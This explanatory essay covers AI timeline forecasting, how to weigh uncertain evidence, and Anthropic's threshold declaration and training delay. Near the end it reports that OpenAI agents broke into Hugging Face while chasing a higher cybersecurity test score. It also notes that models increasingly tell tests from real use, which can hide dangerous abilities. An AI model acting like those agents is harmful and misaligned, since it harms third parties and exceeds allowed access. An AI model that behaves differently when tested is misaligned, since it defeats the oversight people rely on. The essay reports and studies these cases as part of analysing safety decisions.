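The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, shows how easily forecasters can count the same evidence twice. Forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. They cited the faster trend in version 1.1, new models that stayed on the fast trend, and further analysis of existing data, all of which come from METR's chart. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive.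 That judgment is partly new evidence if it came from using the model, but if it came from the model's 12-hour horizon, the same measurement shortened his forecast twice.

Agreement between methods needs the same scrutiny. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group estimated the date of automated coding from time horizons, company revenue, and coding uplift (how much faster AI makes programmers). Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because all three gave nearly the same answer. But he had guessed the inputs for all three, and all three used the same model of AI progress. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs but acknowledged that it might still have been subconsciously biased.

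Lifland and Brendan Halstead, the group's third forecaster, allowed for mistakes in the model that all three methods might share. Halstead lowered the chance of automated coding by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%. Lifland had moved an earlier model's date from December 2028 to 2030 for the same reason, and by August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate.

### How a rate becomes a date

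Most people want to know when AI will be able to do something, so forecasters convert growth rates into dates. Going from a half-hour horizon to a horizon of one working year takes roughly 12 doublings. That would take 62 months at the cautious rate of 5.2 months per doubling, and 52 months at 4.3 months per doubling. How far a forecaster trusts the study therefore changes the date by less than a year.

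A different assumption matters far more. Each doubling might take a little less time than the one before, perhaps because skills learned on long tasks carry over to longer ones, or a little more, because the remaining problems are harder. If the next doubling takes four months, the 12 doublings take:

| Time for each doubling | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| 10% less than the one before | 2.4 years |
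| The same | 4.0 years |
| 10% more | 7.1 years |
| 20% more | 13.2 years |

Over one or two doublings, these assumptions give almost the same growth, so past data can hardly distinguish between them. The AI Futures Project's model includes such a parameter, the Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor. Thomas Kwa of METR reports that changing it can move the date of full coding automation between 2028 and 2050. The model measures progress against computing power and better algorithms rather than calendar time, so the later doublings can take even longer if investment slows.

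This sensitivity is one reason the group now gives most weight to coding uplift. In Kokotajlo's simplified version, AI makes programmers twice as fast today, the extra speed doubles every five months, and companies reach full automation at a 20-fold speed-up. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19 times a programmer's unaided speed. That takes only 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so curvature in the trend has less time to change the forecast.

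But nobody knows today's uplift very well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in a survey. With everything else unchanged, the milestone is 44 months away if uplift starts at 1.04 and 13 months away if it starts at 4.

### A forecast that looked too low after seven weeks

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at 4 hours 49 minutes, and the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by December. Because the recent pace might be faster than that trend, Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The median was 2.3 doublings above the record, close to the cautious update in the example.

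By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and even at two doublings a year, that would reach 38 hours in ten more months. The estimate was very uncertain, though. METR found a horizon of roughly seven hours on private tasks, which would grow to 23 hours at the same pace, almost exactly the January median. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally and also relied on the long tasks the model had solved and on demonstrations such as AI agents writing a C compiler.

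METR's November estimate was about 40 hours, at the upper end of the January range. METR had changed its tasks by November, and newer models may still raise the estimate before the year ends. On the figures so far, the January median was 0.7 doublings too low and the March guess was at least 1.3 doublings too high. Cotra was right to revise the forecast upward, but probably went too far.

The January range of 15 to 40 hours was also too narrow. It implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 doublings, while METR's published interval for Opus 4.5 implied about 0.9 from measurement error alone. A forecast of a measured horizon should have a wider range than the measurement error, because it is also uncertain how much models will improve.

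### Two updates that nearly canceled out

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, but lowered the chance by 2033 only from 50% to 45%. METR's time horizons had doubled every 135 days so far that year, faster than the historical 210 days, but he had thought a much larger jump quite plausible. The fast pace also looked compatible with a single bump when OpenAI released its o3 model. He now expected a doubling about every 170 days.

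At that pace, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would have grown to about 15 hours by November 2026, well short of METR's figure of 40 hours. Greenblatt had already reversed course by spring. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raised the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from 15% to a little under 30%. Several models in a row had exceeded Greenblatt's expectations, and agents had completed software projects that would take people months.

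Converting these percentages to odds shows how much evidence the changes imply. Going from 25% to 15% cuts the odds roughly in half, and going from 15% to between 26% and 30% multiplies them by 2 to 2.4. Greenblatt didn't treat the new evidence as overwhelming either time, and ended up close to the original 25%.

The largest error Greenblatt acknowledged concerned the choice of tasks. He had expected time horizons on easily checked software projects that need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but they were about 20 times as long. Such errors can make a benchmark understate or overstate AI's abilities. Greenblatt also saw evidence for slower progress, because models still had poor judgment in many areas and were improving more slowly there.

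He warned readers against counting one effect twice. More useful AI should speed up AI research, but his earlier forecasts had already assumed this would happen as AI approached full automation. He also called his estimates unstable, because he had moved them moderately later in a single week just by thinking more.

Public opinion swung further during the same months. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that many people considered GPT-5 a flop although it was exactly on the existing trend. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and was astonished by them two months later. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising at its faster pace since 2024. Someone who updated on the index alone would have had much less reason to change their forecast twice.

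### One report, two different updates

After METR's November report on Anthropic, Davidson updated strongly toward AI fully automating AI research soon, but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, AI that has automated its own development improves faster and faster until it reaches superintelligence. The report is strong evidence about when AI research will be automated because slower and faster timelines imply clearly different amounts of progress by now. It is weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, which depends on a feedback loop that has barely begun.

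Davidson divides the loop into three stages. More capable AI does more research work, more research work increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The report made the first stage look much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a moderate rise in capability had added a lot of research work.

At the second stage, computing power for experiments could become the bottleneck. Some economists hold that extra labor achieves little unless computing power also grows faster. If labor has already doubled the pace of progress without faster growth in computing power, the strong form of their view is wrong. But a bottleneck could still appear later, and Davidson always considered that more plausible, so this part of the update was small. Davidson also became slightly more optimistic about how much progress a given amount of research effort produces.

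Someone who doubts METR's judgment that AI caused most of the acceleration should move their forecast less on the first two stages and more on the third, but could still accept the shorter timelines.

### How well forecasters have done

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI and other subjects. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later happened.

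| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters gave these four benchmark results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. If the benchmarks were independent, multiplying each group's four probabilities would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favor of the experts' forecasts. But one surprise in general AI progress could have raised all four scores, and if the four results amount to a single surprise, the ratio would be nearer 2.5. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including ones on climate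 and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a shorter-range test, forecasters did better. The 421 participants were mostly newsletter readers and social media followers who expected very capable AI soon. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and RE-Bench. They were too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 80.9%). Participants expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

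Cotra placed third in that survey, so the forecast that looked too low in March came from someone with a very good record. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. A good record of forecasting benchmarks a year ahead is therefore little help in deciding whose long-range forecast to trust.

Long-range forecasts are still almost impossible to grade because too few of them have reached their dates, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND. They trust the general shift toward earlier dates much more than the dates themselves, because the shift appears across surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform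 people at every task became 13 years earlier, but rewording the question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

### The case for staying near the long-run trend

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the formula either. This is a good reason to hesitate before replacing six years of data with a few recent months.

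There is also a specific reason to expect the recent pace to slow. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing power. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% increases its spending on reinforcement learning 50-fold, even with a fixed budget. After that, this spending can at most double unless the total budget grows.

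The tournament's formula did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasters most clearly underestimated change on AI benchmarks. METR's original trend, a doubling every 212 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, would have reached about eight hours by November 2026, a fifth of METR's estimate. The acceleration Epoch AI found on three measures also counts against the old trend.

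A forecaster extending the trend also has to choose a period. METR's figures imply 1.9 doublings a year since 2019 and 2.8 since 2023. For a forecaster who can't decide between them, an equally weighted mix centers on 2.3 doublings a year, about the same as the cautious update. A forecaster who stays at 1.9 needs a reason to think the faster pace will end soon, and the reinforcement learning argument is the best available. If METR's November estimate holds, that slowdown had not come in time to keep horizons near the old trend line.

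## Whether to act now, hedge or wait

Different actions need different amounts of evidence, so you can't decide what to do from a forecast alone. An 18% chance that time horizons are doubling more than three times a year would be a good reason to spend a week on a contingency plan, but a poor reason to pass a national law.

### The break-even rule

Suppose someone has to choose between acting on a finding and ignoring it. Let p be the probability that the finding holds, L the loss that acting would avoid if it does, and C the cost of acting, which is the same either way. On average, acting is worth p × L − C, so it beats doing nothing when:

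p × L > C

Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even probability, C/L. An action that costs 10 and would avoid a loss of 40 is worth taking if the finding has more than a 25% chance of being true. The cost and the loss can be in money, weeks or any other unit, as long as both use the same one.

Insisting on 95% certainty makes sense only if acting costs almost as much as the loss it would avoid. The p in the rule is the forecaster's probability after discounting for error, and it has to apply to the same tasks and period as the decision. A finding about programming may justify a p of 80% for a software company but 20% for a hospital.

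### What waiting is worth

If p is 0.4 in this example, acting now is worth 0.4 × 40 − 10, or +6. The alternative is to wait for a replication that settles the question. If the finding turns out to be false, the decision-maker has spent nothing. If it turns out to be true, the action goes ahead late and loses a share d of its benefit:

value of waiting = p × ((1 − d) × L − C)

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
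|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0.4 × 40 − 10 | +6 |
| Wait, and lose a quarter of the benefit | 0.4 × (30 − 10) | +8 |
| Wait, and lose 37.5% of the benefit | 0.4 × (25 − 10) | +6 |
| Wait, and lose half the benefit | 0.4 × (20 − 10) | +4 |

Waiting avoids a loss of 10 in the 60% of cases where the finding is false, an average saving of 6. In the 40% of cases where the finding is true, waiting gives up a share d of the gain of 40, an average loss of 16 × d. The average saving and the average loss are equal when d is 37.5%.

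The value of information is how much waiting for further evidence is expected to improve a decision's outcome. An instant, decisive replication would make the decision worth 0.4 × 30, or 12. Acting now is worth 6, so nobody should pay more than the difference of 6 for the replication. If waiting for it forfeits a quarter of the benefit, the gain shrinks to 2, and a replication that costs 3 isn't worth waiting for.

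Waiting can also be worthwhile when acting now is not. When p is 0.2, acting now is worth −2, but waiting is worth +4, even if the delay loses a quarter of the benefit. Someone who decides the evidence is too weak to act on may still have a good reason to gather more.

### When the replication leaves doubt

Few replications of AI findings are decisive. Suppose this one gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the finding holds. A confirmation then raises p from 40% to 73%, and a failure lowers it to 14%. The decision-maker should act after a confirmation and not act after a failure, but will sometimes act on a false finding or miss a true one. With a quarter of the benefit lost to delay, these errors reduce the value of waiting from 8 to 5.2, which is less than the value of acting at once. The replication would have to be right about 86% of the time to make waiting as good as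 acting now.

A weak replication can be useless for the decision even if it is instant and free. If it is right only 60% of the time, a failure lowers p to 31%, which is still above the break-even of 25%, so the decision-maker would act whatever the result. A reanalysis that reuses the original tasks and human timings can easily be this weak. The decision-maker can avoid this problem by asking, before commissioning a replication, which result would change the decision.

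### Why fast progress makes waiting dearer

The sooner the danger arrives, the larger the share of the benefit of preparing that is lost by waiting. Suppose a dangerous capability is four doublings of the time horizon away, the benefit of starting to prepare falls steadily to zero by the time it arrives, and a replication takes six months. If the time horizon doubles twice a year, the capability arrives in 24 months, and waiting for the replication loses a quarter of the benefit. If it doubles four times a year, the capability arrives in 12 months, and waiting loses half.

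Suppose the finding is that the pace has just risen from two doublings a year to four. Waiting does harm only if the finding is true, so the decision-maker should calculate the forfeited share at the faster pace. This puts the value of waiting at +4, so acting now is better. Someone who doubts the finding will tend to use the old pace and wrongly value waiting at +8.

Even at the faster pace, a quick check such as a two-week reanalysis takes only about 4% of the 12 months, while building a new suite of tasks could easily take all 12.

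### Hedging, and actions that can be undone

A decision-maker can also do part of the work now and the rest later. Suppose spending 2 of the 10 on preparations now would cut the share of the benefit lost by waiting from half to a quarter. Spending the other 8 only after a decisive confirmation then has an expected value of 0.4 × (30 − 8) − 2, or +6.8, compared with +6 for acting fully now and +4 for simply waiting.

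Reversibility, or how much of the cost can be recovered if the finding fails, matters even more. If the decision-maker could recover 8 of the 10, acting now would be worth +10.8, and the break-even probability would fall from 25% to about 6%.

| Action | Main cost | If the finding fails | Evidence that can justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a published forecast | A few hours, and some credibility if it happens often | The forecaster changes it back | One sound result, suitably discounted |
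| Commission a replication | Money and researchers' time | The money is gone, but it has bought the answer | A finding that would change a decision if true |
| Prepare a plan | Weeks of staff time | The plan may be useful later | A small chance of a large loss |
| Move money | Whatever else the money would have paid for | Later payments can stop, but earlier ones are spent | A result that survives reanalysis and covers similar work |
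| Delay a model | Revenue and a lead over rivals | Training can restart, but the lost weeks don't come back | A moderate chance of a serious loss that the extra time would help to prevent |
| Pass a law | Compliance costs for many companies, often for years | Repeal takes another political effort | Independent replication on different tasks, or a law that expires |

The order is only a rough guide, because an action's burden depends on its design. A funder who pays in quarterly installments can stop after the first, and a law that only requires companies to publish test results is far less burdensome than a ban and also produces evidence.

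Laws take a long time to pass as well as to repeal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. If legislators wait for strong evidence before they start drafting, the drafting time adds to the delay. They can avoid this by writing the bill early and deciding later whether to pass it.

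### The evidence dilemma

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the policymaker's version of this problem the "evidence dilemma." AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't recommend specific policies.

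Some people want strong precautions before the evidence is conclusive. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. On this view L is enormous, so even a small p is enough to justify acting.

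That reasoning lets a large enough L justify almost anything unless C gets the same scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. If a pause could let them do so, C might be a catastrophe too. But Amodei also wants AI companies to slow down, and had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that risk prevention needs time to keep up with capabilities.

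Lifland and Amodei both think AI is advancing dangerously fast. They disagree about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe and how serious the downsides of a pause would be. Another replication of METR's growth rates would do little to settle either question.

Other people worry more about burdensome rules built on results that later weaken. They have a statistical reason to worry, since striking first results tend to be larger than the true effect. A rule based on the 19% slowdown in METR's programmer trial, for example, would have looked outdated within a year. So would a decision to put off preparing for AI-assisted research because of that slowdown, since it would have relied on the same provisional result.

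An expiry date can make a rule acceptable on weaker evidence. Suppose a rule costs 5 a year, has to run for four years to avoid a loss of 40, and is useless if the finding is false. If nobody can repeal it early, it costs 20 and is worth adopting only if the finding is more than 50% likely to be true. If it lapses after a year unless researchers have confirmed the finding, it costs only 5 when the finding is false, and the threshold falls to 20%. This works only if good evidence arrives within the year, so the rule should include funding for replication.

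### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger is a commitment, made before the evidence arrives, to take a specific action if a measure crosses a set level. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Many such frameworks contain triggers. Setting the level beforehand lets people weigh C and L without a deadline and prepare the response. It also stops them from choosing the level after seeing the result.

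Measurement error will sometimes set off a trigger too early or too late. METR's interval for Anthropic's speed-up, for example, ran from 1.5 to 2.8. With errors of that size, a company whose true speed-up was 1.7 would measure 2 or more about 15% of the time, and one whose true speed-up was 2.3 would measure less than 2 about 19% of the time.

The break-even rule helps to decide where to set the trigger. If the danger starts at a speed-up of 2 and the break-even probability is 25%, the trigger should be a measured speed-up of about 1.8, because at that point there is already a 25% chance that the true value exceeds 2. With a trigger at 2, you would not act until the chance was 50%.

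A trigger for action may never go off if it depends on a saturated test. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low" in August, but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of their November update that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure." Bengio and colleagues say that models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

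A good trigger for action includes instructions for when its measure stops working. One option is to treat the threshold as crossed until another measure suggests otherwise. Several AI companies did something similar in 2025, when they could not rule out through testing that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards, which cost much less than withholding them.

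Vague thresholds cause a different problem, as Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" the pace of progress doubling, so that one year brings two years of progress at the baseline rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

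"Plausibly" and "substantial" are not defined numerically. The answer can also depend on the choice of analysis, since METR's ratios for Anthropic fell both above and below two. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Three days later, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it, but called that judgment uncertain.

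The organization that sets a trigger can also rewrite it. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the threshold, as voluntary (Anthropic, 2026), and it introduced new versions on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes. Such revisions can be improvements. In May, METR had criticized Anthropic's argument that the risk was very low, saying it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. But a threshold that a company can change whenever it likes constrains the company only as long as outsiders notice changes and object.

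### Anthropic acts on an expectation

Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Zinner compared this filing with two earlier versions. On 26 October, Anthropic had warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened to it before.

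A company that has missed one acceleration has good reason to act on expectations. Benchmark trends are lagging indicators, because by the time they show faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it. In May, METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which was some evidence that the trend would continue.

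However, outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a trend. Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not publish. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of it from a securities filing.

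The declaration committed Anthropic to fairly modest steps. Its policy calls for recording critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behavior by staff or AI systems. It also calls for ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether models behave as intended, and progress reports that outsiders review. Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to them alone. Most of the steps it did commit to would be useful even if the expected acceleration never came, so an uncertain forecast was enough to justify them.

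Anthropic gave up more by delaying training. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the key paragraph, where Amodei says the delay is meant to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve alignment. He doesn't cite the threshold there, so the declaration may not have caused the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to alignment and other projects.

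Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project modeled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 6% of the delay, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its research, so improvements found in the meantime can still go into the January run.

The delay therefore does very little to hold back dangerous capabilities. But Amodei's stated aim was to gain time for security and alignment, and 100 people can do about 600 person-weeks of work in six weeks. That work has value whether or not METR's estimate of a doubled pace is right. In the earlier example, a benefit of 8 that arrives even if the finding is false has the same effect as recovering 8 of the cost, and lowers the break-even probability to about 6%. The delay could therefore be a sensible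 response to weak evidence if Anthropic uses the time well.

A precaution that is easy to take can also offer little protection. If AI research really is accelerating as fast as METR thinks, two or three days will make almost no difference, and a decision-maker who believes this needs to consider larger steps. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. This wait is a third as long as the training delay, but it applies to every new model and interrupts the use of AI to improve AI. Lifland estimates that applying it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.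 These estimates are medians of wide distributions from a single model of AI progress.

Critics had doubted that Anthropic would slow down. When the company earlier called for a way to coordinate a global slowdown, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the call was genuine (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The delay is some evidence against that view, because Anthropic gave up six weeks in a close race. However, Lifland's estimate suggests that it lost little of its progress.

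Waiting for certainty about a risk can mean waiting until it is too late to prevent the harm, as happened at OpenAI. The company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

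Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's delay doesn't yet meet that standard. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. "Satisfied" is vague, but Anthropic could fix that before January by publishing the security and alignment tests that the next model has to pass before training starts.
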